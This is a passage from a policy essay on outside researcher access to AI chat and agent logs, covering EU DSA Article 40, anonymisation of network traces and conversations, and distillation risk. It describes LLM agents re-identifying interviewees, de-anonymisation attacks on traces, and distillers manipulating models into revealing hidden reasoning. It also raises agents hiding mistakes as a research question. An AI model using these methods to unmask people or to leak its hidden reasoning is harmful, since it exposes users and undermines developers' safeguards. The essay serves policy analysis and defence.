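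They also found that WildChat conversations grew longer and contained more small talk between 2023 and 2025, which they read as a sign of growing companionship. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found irregular traffic in the later part of WildChat, which makes that reading doubtful unless the trend was already visible before September 2024.

### Who is missing from the sample

The people in these collections had to find a research website, post a link or join a panel. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* states that none of the three collections it used is a random sample of conversations with AI. It treats ShareChat as evidence only about what people make public. People in a crisis are unlikely to post their conversations with AI.

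*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) shows how much the source of the data matters. It applied the Observatory's list of features to samples from three collections, using the same model and settings each time. One of these, ShareGPT, consists of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. A conversation can belong to several categories.

| Type of request | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT |
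|---|---|---|---|
| Generating content | 77.4% | 57.3% | 79.5% |
| Finding information | 33.5% | 42.0% | 57.8% |
| Advice and recommendations | 29.0% | 28.9% | 57.4% |
| Role-play | 3.0% | 9.3% | 7.6% |

People ask chatbots for advice 29% of the time in one collection and 57% of the time in another, and neither figure is an estimate for all users.

A larger sample doesn't remove this bias, but it helps with rare events. The table shows the average number of cases each collection would contain if a problem occurred at a given rate.

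| Collection | Conversations | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Observatory | 24,521 | 25 | 0.2 |
| One sample in Anthropic's pilot | About 250,000 | 250 | 2.5 |
| WildChat, first release | 1,039,785 | 1,040 | 10 |
| *State of the Prompt* | 3.4 million | 3,400 | 34 |

The complaint that user-supplied data are too small is fair for the Observatory but no longer applies to the biggest panel. Companies hold far more data than any of these datasets contain, though the samples they have given outsiders are not always larger than what users supplied.

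Public datasets are also dated. *sharetrawl*, a collection of 244,484 shared conversations with weekly updates, reports that public datasets lag by 6 to 12 months and often remove harmful output. The first release of WildChat consists mainly of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so researchers can learn little from it about how a model from late 2026 handles the same requests.

### Agent logs and the comparison with internet measurement

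User-supplied data are least informative about agents. ShareChat's records have fields for text, citations, displayed reasoning and code, depending on the chatbot, but none for tool calls. In the invoicing example, the manager could donate the prompt but may have no way to download the software company's record of what the agent did.

Programming agents are a partial exception because their users can often keep full transcripts, as METR's staff did. A panel of programmers could donate their transcripts to researchers, but if the transcripts contain an employer's code, the researchers would need the employer's consent instead of the AI company's.

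Network researchers can collect more for themselves, because computers on the internet answer messages from strangers. A researcher with one fast machine can probe every address in IPv4, the older and still common internet addressing system, in under an hour and learn which computers respond and what software some of them run. Researchers who control blocks of unused addresses can also record the traffic that scanners and worms send there. No network operator has to approve either kind of study, although operators can block the probes.

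The closest AI equivalent to probing a server is sending prompts to a chatbot and recording the replies. This measures the system but doesn't show what other people ask or what happens to them. Network researchers had the same limit. They could map the internet without permission, but to study real users' traffic they needed their own network or an arrangement like PREDICT. Conversations and agent logs are comparable to that traffic, which is why some supporters of independent access want a legal right to them.

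### How Article 40 works

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 requires these services to give researchers data under two separate rights.

| | Article 40(4) | Article 40(12) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data that the company holds, including data the public can't see | Data that anyone can already see in the service |
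| Researchers | Those whom a regulator has vetted | A wider group, including staff of non-profit bodies, without vetting by a regulator |
| Purpose | To study systemic risks in the EU, or how well the company reduces them | To study systemic risks in the EU |
| First decision | The regulator | The company |

The regulator for the first right is the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the company has its EU base. For OpenAI, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers in another country may apply through their own coordinator, which makes a first assessment, but the Irish regulator decides.

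Suppose the team studying emotional dependence applied for ChatGPT conversations. Its members would have to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who pays for the study, show that they can keep the data safe, and promise to publish the results free of charge. Their application would have to show that the study needs these data, that the request is proportionate, and that the results will help people understand a systemic risk. The law's list of such risks includes serious harm to mental well-being, so this team would have a good argument. A team studying whether agents hide their mistakes would find it harder to fit its question to the list.

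If the regulator approves, it sends the company a reasoned request with a deadline. The company then has 15 days to ask for a change, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of the service or confidential information such as trade secrets. The company must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. Under PREDICT, by contrast, the data provider sat on the board that approved applications.

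### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service to come under these rules. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites an earlier figure of 120.4 million, from October 2025.

The duties apply from January 2027, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* and other legal analysts. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* gives the deadline as the end of November, but the four months it mentions end in late December. Researchers therefore can't yet have used Article 40 to get data about ChatGPT.

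It is not settled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission called it "a hybrid service" because it sometimes searches the web and sometimes answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision doesn't appear to separate these functions. They compare it with the Commission's designation of Snapchat, which covered its social network but not its private messages.

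OpenAI could use the Snapchat precedent to argue that ordinary chat is outside the law. Researchers could reply that Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from the service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system. They add that even if this argument fails, Article 34 still lets regulators look at how the underlying model affects the information people receive.

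If Article 40 covers only search, the dependence study might get data on which sources ChatGPT cites on depression but none of the conversations it needs. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every night about a divorce may never trigger a web search.

Article 40(12) offers even less here. It gives a right to public data, which is valuable on social networks because public posts are a large part of the service. But ChatGPT conversations are private unless a user shares a link, and Yan and colleagues collected more than 100,000 shared conversations without relying on a legal right of access. The advertisements that OpenAI now plans to show in ChatGPT in Europe may be more useful, because the DSA requires a searchable public archive of them.

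The law also does not cover many systems that safety researchers care about. A company that sells an invoicing agent to a few thousand businesses will never have 45 million users, and a popular chatbot without a search function may not count as a search engine under the law.

### What happened with social media platforms

Social media companies had voluntary access schemes before the DSA, and some withdrew them. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data interface in 2023. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. These decisions are some of the best evidence for the view that access should not depend on consent, because both companies made them despite years of published research that used the data.

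The legal right has been slow to replace them. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also made access to public data too burdensome. All three cases concerned Article 40(12), under which the company decides first and a dissatisfied researcher depends on a regulator or court to act.

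Article 40(4) has a shorter record, because researchers could not apply under its detailed rules until October 2025. Vermeulen and Lemoine report one project that bears directly on AI, in which the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether the AI summaries in Google's search results take readers away from news websites. This suggests the procedure can work for an AI feature inside a designated search engine, but one project is too few to show how companies will respond to requests for private conversations.

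The United States has no equivalent. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators introduced in 2021 and again in 2023, would have let the National Science Foundation approve research projects and required large social media companies to supply the data. Congress passed neither version, and the bill was about platforms, not chatbots. The policy writer Anton Leicht has a narrower idea. As MINT Research summarises it, AI developers would have to share detailed usage data with government statistical agencies. Companies could then no longer choose whether to share the data, but university researchers would still need the agencies to give them access.

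### The case for voluntary schemes

Supporters of voluntary access reply that it produces results sooner. Verfassungsblog estimates that investigations under the DSA typically take 18 to 24 months, while Anthropic's pilot went from its first partnerships to publication in six months. The comparison is a little unfair, because these investigations follow a suspected breach, and an ordinary data request shouldn't need an investigation. But if the company resists a request, the researcher may have to wait for one, and by then the model may no longer be in use.

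Companies can also give willing partners help that is hard to specify in a legal order. Transluce, one of the four organisations in OpenAI's embedded assessments, used more than 50,000 simulated conversations to test how 77 versions of AI systems respond to people in a mental health crisis. It needed to know how real users talk about these crises to make the simulations realistic, so OpenAI and Anthropic scanned a week of chats and sent it anonymous patterns without the conversations (Fried and Mills, 2026, *AI safety gaps*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how their consumer apps differ from the programming interfaces that most outside testers use.

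Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and fiction about suicide, even when the user was clearly in distress. An unwilling company might have responded to the same request by sending a large file without explaining its fields.

Access required by law also brings political and legal fights. Amazon and Zalando have challenged their DSA designations in the EU courts, although OpenAI has not publicly challenged its own. Verfassungsblog describes American retaliation against European regulation of technology companies, including visa bans on officials. It also cites estimates that a single large platform spends from $150 million to €260 million a year to comply with the DSA. Those sums cover every duty under the law, and access for researchers is probably a small part.

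These are good reasons to keep voluntary schemes, but they apply mainly to studies that a company is willing to support. Transluce's project suited the companies, which were already trying to improve their models' responses to people in crisis. A company would have less reason to support a study of whether its chatbot keeps lonely users talking in order to sell subscriptions, and it could decline without giving a reason.

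A legal right to access could improve voluntary schemes even if researchers seldom used it. A company that expects a regulator to order access has more reason to offer reasonable terms first, and researchers who can apply elsewhere have less reason to soften their findings. For chatbots, that pressure depends on whether Article 40 covers ordinary conversations. If it covers only search, OpenAI can refuse to share data for the dependence study, just as it could before the designation, and the researchers will have to recruit data donors.

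## The privacy objection: whether packet headers and conversations can be made anonymous

The privacy case for keeping logs closed starts with the users, who have no veto over the release of their conversations, whether OpenAI chooses to share them or a regulator orders it to. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs that they may have kept from everyone else, and they didn't agree to let strangers study what they wrote. Every extra copy of a log is also one more that a thief can steal, a court can demand or a bankrupt company can sell. A trustworthy researcher and a strict ethics board can't rule this out, because neither controls what happens to the records years later.

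Two disputes in the United States show that court orders and sales are realistic dangers, though neither dispute was about research access.

### Twenty million conversations in court

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. They proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations and later accepted 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded customers of OpenAI's business, education and programming products, so the people who lost privacy were ordinary users.

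In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI (2025) asked the district court to overturn the order. The company had offered to search the sample for text from the publishers' articles and hand over the matches, and to use automated classifiers to measure what people were doing in the rest. The publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were specifically relevant to their claims, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

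Wang accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere but pointed to the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting use of the logs as protections. A district judge upheld the decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Wang also told OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it had a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

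OpenAI had an obvious interest in giving its opponents less evidence. In August 2026, it was less protective of privacy in a separate lawsuit, where it argued that the user had consented to terms saying prompts may go to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). The next month, two other users sued, alleging that outside companies had reviewed millions of conversations without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

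Still, the best argument in OpenAI's brief is that removing a name and phone number from a conversation about someone's immigration status leaves the rest just as private. That argument doesn't depend on the company's motives. The Times had made a similar point about its own staff's chatbot logs, and the court had refused to make the newspaper hand them over.

Deleting logs quickly would protect users best, but a company that does so during a lawsuit takes a risk. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Research access creates a similar conflict, because researchers need old logs to trace a failure back to its beginning.

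### Character.AI's bankruptcy

The AI companion service Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform, including users' chats, up for auction. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of the data (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises a statement by California's attorney general about a sale involving more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data linked each chat to the user's profile and included IP addresses and risk scores for users the company had flagged. Those scores would be useful to both safety researchers and blackmailers. The company had told users in its privacy policy that it didn't sell personal information. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they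 would never sell’ data, AGs say*, adds that only one bidder was disclosed before the auction, and that this bidder had come into existence one day before it was selected.

In early December, Character.ai announced that a buyer had won its auction (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). If the court approves the sale, the buyer will receive users' data, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

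Keeping researchers out would not have protected users in either case, because both companies held the logs for their own purposes, but excluding researchers does limit the number of copies. A university can also receive a court order or suffer a break-in, and the harm would depend on what somebody could learn from its copy.

### Hiding addresses in a network trace

Packet headers are easier to anonymize than conversations because their most sensitive details are in known places. An IP address has 32 bits, usually written as four numbers, and its first bits show which network a machine belongs to. *On the Utility of Anonymized Flow Traces for Anomaly Detection* (2008) describes five common ways to hide addresses. The table applies them to the addresses of two neighbouring machines, using invented replacement values.

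| Method | 10.1.2.3 becomes | 10.1.2.77 becomes | What a researcher can still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmarking: one value for every address | 0.0.0.0 | 0.0.0.0 | Total traffic, but not who sent it |
| Truncation of the last 8 bits | 10.1.2.0 | 10.1.2.0 | The real network, but not separate machines |
| Random permutation | 198.51.100.9 | 192.0.2.140 | Separate machines, but not which are neighbours |
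| Partial prefix-preserving permutation | 203.0.113.91 | 203.0.113.200 | Separate machines, and which share a network |
| Prefix-preserving permutation | 203.0.113.150 | 203.0.113.212 | Separate machines, and how closely related any two addresses are |

Prefix-preserving anonymisation is popular because many studies require knowing which machines are on the same network. For example, if a worm attacks every machine on one network before moving to the next, that pattern will still be visible after the addresses are replaced.

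In binary, 10.1.2.3 ends in 00000011 and 10.1.2.77 ends in 01001101. The first three numbers, which take up 24 bits, are identical, and so is the next bit. The addresses therefore share 25 leading bits and differ at the 26th. Their replacements end in 10010110 (150) and 11010100 (212), so they also share exactly 25 bits. *Sharing Computer Network Logs for Security and Privacy* gives a formal definition, which amounts to this: if Pₙ(x) means the first n bits of address x, and τ(x) is its replacement, then for every n from 1 to 32,

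Pₙ(x) = Pₙ(y) if and only if Pₙ(τ(x)) = Pₙ(τ(y)).

The same rule helps an attacker. Someone who discovers that 203.0.113.150 is really 10.1.2.3 can tell that the real address behind 203.0.113.212 has the same first 25 bits as 10.1.2.3 and a different 26th bit. That leaves 64 possibilities, from 10.1.2.64 to 10.1.2.127, out of about 4.3 billion addresses. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Coull, Wright and colleagues, 2007) explains that, in general, if two addresses share their first m bits, unmasking one reveals the first m + 1 bits of the other.

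An attacker can get a first match between a real address and its anonymised version through injection or fingerprinting. In an injection attack, the attacker sends recognisable traffic to known addresses during the recording, then looks for it in the published trace. In a fingerprinting attack, they look for a machine whose traffic they can already describe. *Preserving Both Privacy and Utility in Network Trace Anonymization* (2018) warns that an attacker who can do either across all parts of a network could unmask the whole trace.

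### Finding servers without sending a packet

Coull and colleagues used only anonymised traces and public information, without planting anything in the traces. Their work prompted Allman and Paxson's warning to internet providers.

One of Coull and colleagues' targets was a set of traces from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose team had taken more care than most. The team had deleted packet contents and router traffic. They had also scrambled the network and machine parts of internal addresses separately, so that unmasking one machine would reveal little about machines on other networks. Coull and colleagues looked for a server called ee.lbl.gov by process of elimination.

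1. Public address records suggested the size of the server's network. Ten of the 29 networks in the traces were the right size.
2. Search engines showed that the network had at least three busy web servers. Six networks fitted.
3. The server handled e-mail, web pages and file transfers. Only two networks contained a busy machine that did all three.
4. Only one network met every condition, and the server stood out within it because of its unusual mix of services.

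To tell ordinary web servers apart, the researchers compared how many different clients each one served with how popular its site appeared to be in a search engine. They also mapped the laboratory's routers, whose own traffic was missing, using the router hardware addresses that other packets still carried.

Nobody confirmed the Berkeley matches, so they remain well-supported guesses. The team could check its answers on traces from Johns Hopkins University and two other networks. Overall, it reported identifying 66% to 100% of the important mail servers and 28.6% to 50% of the important web servers, which are harder to tell apart. These percentages come from small numbers of servers. At Johns Hopkins, for example, the team found two of three mail servers and three of seven web servers.

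The attack identified servers, not people. Coull and colleagues said it was unclear how much their findings threatened a network's users. In the cancer clinic example, the university's web server would be easier to find than the student's laptop. An attacker who learned which server belonged to the clinic would still have only a coded address for the student.

### What stronger protection costs

Every defence that Coull and colleagues considered removes something that researchers use.

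| Defence | What it hides | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hardware addresses, or publishing only summaries of connections | The layout of routers | Header details that many network studies need |
| Changing port numbers | Which services a machine offers, though timing and packet sizes may still reveal them | Simple classification of traffic |
| Deleting the most unusual machines | The easiest targets | A realistic picture of the traffic |
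| Concealing who supplied the trace | The public information to compare it with | Other researchers' ability to verify results |

They also considered keeping the data on secure servers that researchers use remotely, or having the data holder's own staff run the analysis. The second option resembles the query access that Anthropic now offers. They expected it to protect privacy better than the anonymisation methods of the time, but to hinder many kinds of research.

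### Why deleting names from a chat fails

In a conversation, almost any detail may identify someone. Even with names removed, the prompt from the invoicing example still describes a firm that can't pay Friday's wages and a manager who is going into hospital on Thursday. An employee would recognise the firm at once, and a stranger might be able to identify it if the conversation also mentioned its trade and town.

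In 2006, the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from the queries. OpenAI cited the case in its dispute with the newspaper. Identifying someone this way now takes less effort, because a language model with web search can do much of the reporters' work.

#### Anthropic's interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some identifying details removed, in which its AI interviewer asked people about using AI at work. The interviewer asked the 125 scientists who took part to describe a recent research project, and their answers made them unusually easy to trace.

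*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used one model to select the interviews that discussed published work, then had an AI agent search the web for the publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) instead summarised each interview as a profile and asked an agent to find the person. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews.

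| Study | Interviews tested | Apparent matches | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 (25%) | Compared the interview with the publication by hand |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 (27%) | Compared the interview with the person's academic profile by hand |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 participants | 43 (3.4%) | Required the same name in at least three of four runs |

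The two higher rates apply only to scientists who talked about their research. Six and nine matches are about 5% and 7% of all 125 scientists. None of the researchers had a list of the real participants, so they couldn't be certain of any match. Wen and Li's check is the weakest, since a model can make the same mistake four times. Some of Li's matches narrowed the search to a paper's authors rather than one person, although a thesis has only one author.

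Li told Anthropic about the problem the day after the release and suggested hiding the dataset and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to publication of the raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the description of the dataset but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. Participants may have had a different impression, because the AI interviewer promised those in the general workforce interviews that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them.

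#### Tests with known answers

Researchers can measure accuracy properly only if they already know who the people are. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent a description of each person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. It cost $1 to $4 per person.

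Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews about real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. They tested 15 combinations of models and settings, and the best five each named 47% to 48% of the people. Three models named 15% to 28% without searching the web, using what they had learned in training. A data holder therefore can't rely on a lack of internet access to stop an attacker.

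The models' confidence was also a useful guide to which guesses were correct. For the six strongest combinations with web search, between 89% and 97% of high-confidence names were correct. Someone with a large collection of transcripts could discard the low-confidence guesses and pursue the rest.

These rates overstate how often members of the general public would be identified, since people who link their accounts or introduce themselves online are easier to find than most. The rates also varied by occupation. On average, a combination confidently identified 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, probably because a professor's field, university and publications together point to one person.

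None of the experiments used private chatbot logs. A single question about a rash may reveal much less about someone than an interview about their job, but six months of conversations from one account, which the study of emotional dependence requires, could reveal much more. The tests also assumed that the attacker was a stranger, whereas a husband may recognise his wife's conversation in a dataset without any software.

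### Removing more than names

Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of their artificial interviews, all of which at least one model had already identified. The success rates are averages over 12 combinations of models and settings.

| Treatment of the text | Characters changed | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar items | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking them and rewording the text | 1.50% | 45.9% |
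| Deleting passages that a specially trained model marked as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After standard masking, at least one model still identified 85.3% of the people. The sample contained only people whom a model had identified before, so that figure does not apply to all interviews. False details still left 99 of the 143 people (69%) identifiable by at least one model. Some models detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors.

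An attacker can try several models, so the chance that at least one succeeds matters more to the person in the transcript than the average success rate. Wen and Li also instructed the models to protect privacy, which cut average success to 21.6%. A data holder can't depend on this because the attacker writes the instructions.

False details can also undermine a safety study. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much insulin would be dangerous. Whether the reply was appropriate may depend on whether the user is a nurse or a distressed teenager, and the defence would change exactly this kind of detail. Deleting the detail would also leave the researcher unable to judge the reply.

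The New York Times case shows how easily people disagree about the right amount of redaction. In January 2026, Judge Wang called the extent of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and redact less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). Outside researchers would have trouble judging a company's redactions because they can't see what was removed.

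Some people would object to a stranger reading a conversation about their affair even if it were perfectly anonymous. Researchers can meet that objection only by getting consent or by using a method in which no outsider reads the text.

### The Imperial College audit

Anthropic's query tool releases only totals and descriptions of groups, but those could still expose someone. Before publishing the results of its 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The lab had two weeks to try to identify users or cause any other harm listed in the company's threat model, a statement of the attacks a system should withstand. Anthropic gave the lab $1,000 in Claude credits and offered more.

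The threat model assumes a "motivated intruder", the UK data protection regulator's term for a competent person who wants to identify someone and will use any public source. Anthropic also assumed that the intruder has the most capable AI models and knows how the tool works, including the researchers' questions and the length of the sampling period. An attack succeeds if it causes one of four harms.

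| Harm | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|
| Linking a person to their use of Claude | Showing that a named person discussed their bankruptcy |
| Learning a sensitive fact about a person | Inferring that someone has a serious illness |
| Learning something about a small group | Finding out something sensitive about members of one local congregation |
| Linking an organisation to a private activity | Discovering a company's unannounced product plans |

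Narrowing a cluster of conversations about ending a relationship to 20 real people could count as a success for the intruder, even if no one is singled out. The same result would matter much less for a cluster about swimming.

According to Anthropic, the Imperial team identified no users and found no violation of the threat model. The team linked one cluster to a popular open source project with high confidence, because the cluster's description contained phrases distinctive to that software. Many unrelated people used the project, so the link exposed nobody. Linking a cluster to a company's internal software would be more serious, but the pilot excluded business customers, and such software would appear in the results only if many unrelated people used it. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and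 try Imperial's method on future releases.

The audit is good evidence that this set of results was safe to publish. Money was probably not the team's main constraint, because $1,000 would pay for at least 2,000 attempts at Li's price of under 50 cents each. But only one team took part, and the public account of its work comes from Anthropic. The published threat model is also an updated version of the one the team received, and it now says that identifying a widely used tool is not a privacy harm in itself. The threat model leaves out the security of Anthropic's own systems, so the audit didn't test whether someone could steal the original conversations.

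#### Recovering a hidden number

Anthropic's threat model includes an example of a small leak that the tool's minimum sizes don't prevent. Suppose a cluster contains 100 conversations, and the results put 70% in the "low frustration" category and 29% in "medium". The tool hides the "high" category because it is too small, but anyone can subtract the other two from 100% and learn that it contains one conversation.

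Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it leads to one of the four harms in the table. That is reasonable for one frustrated user among 100 strangers. It would be less reassuring if the category were "describes a plan for suicide" and the cluster covered a small profession whose members know one another.

Rounding to the nearest 10% would help protect privacy. The results would then show 70% and 30%, and the last conversation would no longer appear separately. But rounding also hides rare events, which safety researchers often want to find.

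#### Planted conversations

Anthropic also considered a version of the injection attack in which someone plants conversations with Claude to push a target's conversations into a small, revealing cluster. It judged this possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because the attacker wouldn't know the dates of the sample or the researcher's question in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in the random sample and then pass human review. A complete network trace offers less protection because it includes every planted packet. A company that shares AI records in any form can take the same precautions by drawing a random sample and announcing its dates only afterwards.

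### Which lessons carry over

The main lesson from network traces is to judge a release by what other information an attacker could combine it with, rather than by which fields look sensitive. The Berkeley team removed the obvious details, but search engines still provided the missing information. With AI records, the risk can grow after release. Li points out that some scientists described work still under review, and their interviews will become easier to trace when the papers are published.

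Agent logs without any text resemble packet headers closely enough that trace anonymisation is a useful guide. A company could replace account names with codes and make the times less precise. But a firm whose agent uses an unusual mix of tools might still stand out, as ee.lbl.gov did because of its mix of services. These logs would therefore still need a contract that forbids re-identification, as PREDICT's headers did.

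Someone who publishes a prefix-preserved trace can calculate how much one unmasked address would reveal about its neighbours, but no comparable formula exists for conversations about personal matters such as a divorce. The company can only test its data by trying to identify users with the best available models, and data that passes this year may fail against next year's models. PREDICT avoided this difficulty by excluding content.

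The privacy objection is therefore strong against sharing copies of conversations, even without names, but much weaker against sharing checked totals from logs the company keeps anyway. For the study of emotional dependence, sending a university 250,000 conversations with the names removed would be hard to justify. The team could instead run its analysis on the company's machines, receive only totals, and read only the conversations of volunteers who had agreed to it.

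## The commercial objection: trade secrets, competitors and safeguards

A company could agree that checked totals protect its users and still refuse to release them, because they might help its competitors or people who are suing it. It would have stronger grounds for withholding transcripts, because an AI developer's logs contain the text it sells. A rival that obtains enough of that text can build a competing model for much less than the original cost and leave out the safeguards. This would also put the public at risk, and nobody could undo the copying.

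Network operators also had commercial worries about sharing security data. Moore and colleagues list what organisations fear exposing, including network configurations, security controls, trade secrets and customer relationships. The possible consequences include lost revenue, shareholder claims, attacks on exposed weaknesses and a damaged reputation. Most of these concerns have a close counterpart in AI.

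| What the company wants to protect | Network operator | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal design | The layout of the network and its defences | System instructions, and reasoning that the model produces but users don't see |
| Weaknesses | Faults that nobody has repaired | Conversations in which a user got around a safeguard |
| Customers | Who they are and whom they contact | Who they are, plus the documents and plans they put into prompts |
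| Business plans | Where traffic is growing | Which features and subjects are becoming popular |
| Reputation | News of a break-in | Examples of harmful replies, which may also become evidence in a lawsuit |
| The product itself | Little, since packet headers don't help anyone build a network | Replies that can train a competing model |

### How a log can train a competing model

Distillation means training one model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a widely used and legitimate method, which developers apply to their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can also distill a developer's model without permission.

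1. The rival collects a large number of prompts.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the replies.
3. The student reads each prompt and predicts the teacher's reply one token at a time.
4. Training adjusts the student so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens the teacher actually wrote.

The adjustment reduces a quantity called the loss. For a prompt x and a reply made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

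L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gave to each token after reading the prompt and the earlier part of the reply. If the student gave the right token a probability of 0.1, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss. At 0.9, it adds only about 0.1. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

A chat log contains both prompts and replies, so anyone who has one can immediately start training a model on it. Nicholas cites an early example, the open model Vicuna. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, made it for $300 by training Meta's LLaMA on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The invented study of emotional dependence would use 250,000 conversations, more than three times as many.

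The most valuable part of a log may be the reasoning the model produces before its answer, which developers often hide from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who began trying to extract this reasoning in July 2026. They manipulated the model into reproducing it and did not get into stored conversations.

Safety researchers want the same material for a different purpose. The invoicing agent's reasoning might show whether it noticed that it was writing to the wrong address. A company could keep the reasoning on its own machines and let researchers ask fixed questions about it, such as how often an agent recognised a mistake and carried on.

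### Whether research copies would add to the danger

Rivals already collect replies on a much larger scale than most researchers would need. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic linked Alibaba to a later campaign of 151 million exchanges between May and July. If each of the 250,000 conversations in the dependence study contained ten exchanges, the study's total would be less than 2% of that campaign's.

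These counts come from Anthropic, which has a stake in the matter, but three US security agencies make similar accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026).

Rivals can also buy other people's conversations with AI systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, unofficial services in China resell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, save their customers' prompts and Claude's replies, and sell them as training data. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade harder to stop than direct attacks.

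So a company can't protect its replies completely by turning researchers away. But giving researchers a copy still adds a risk of leaks, which may soon matter more. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. If that reduction lasts, a leaked research dataset will become more valuable to rivals because they will get less data elsewhere.

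Approved researchers can be the source of a leak. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA, a model that Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. Someone then published all of it on a file-sharing network. A leaked log would be just as hard to recall as a leaked model.

The law may not help much. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation counts as theft if copyright doesn't cover what a model writes. Contracts therefore matter more. A company can forbid a researcher to train models on its logs, but the contract doesn't bind a thief or a stranger who downloads a leaked copy.

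Sharing only aggregate output removes nearly all of this danger. A student model can't learn to program from a table showing that 12% of conversations were about programming. The risk of distillation is a good reason to refuse copies of transcripts, especially ones that include the model's reasoning, but it doesn't justify refusing counts.

### Conversations that show how safeguards fail

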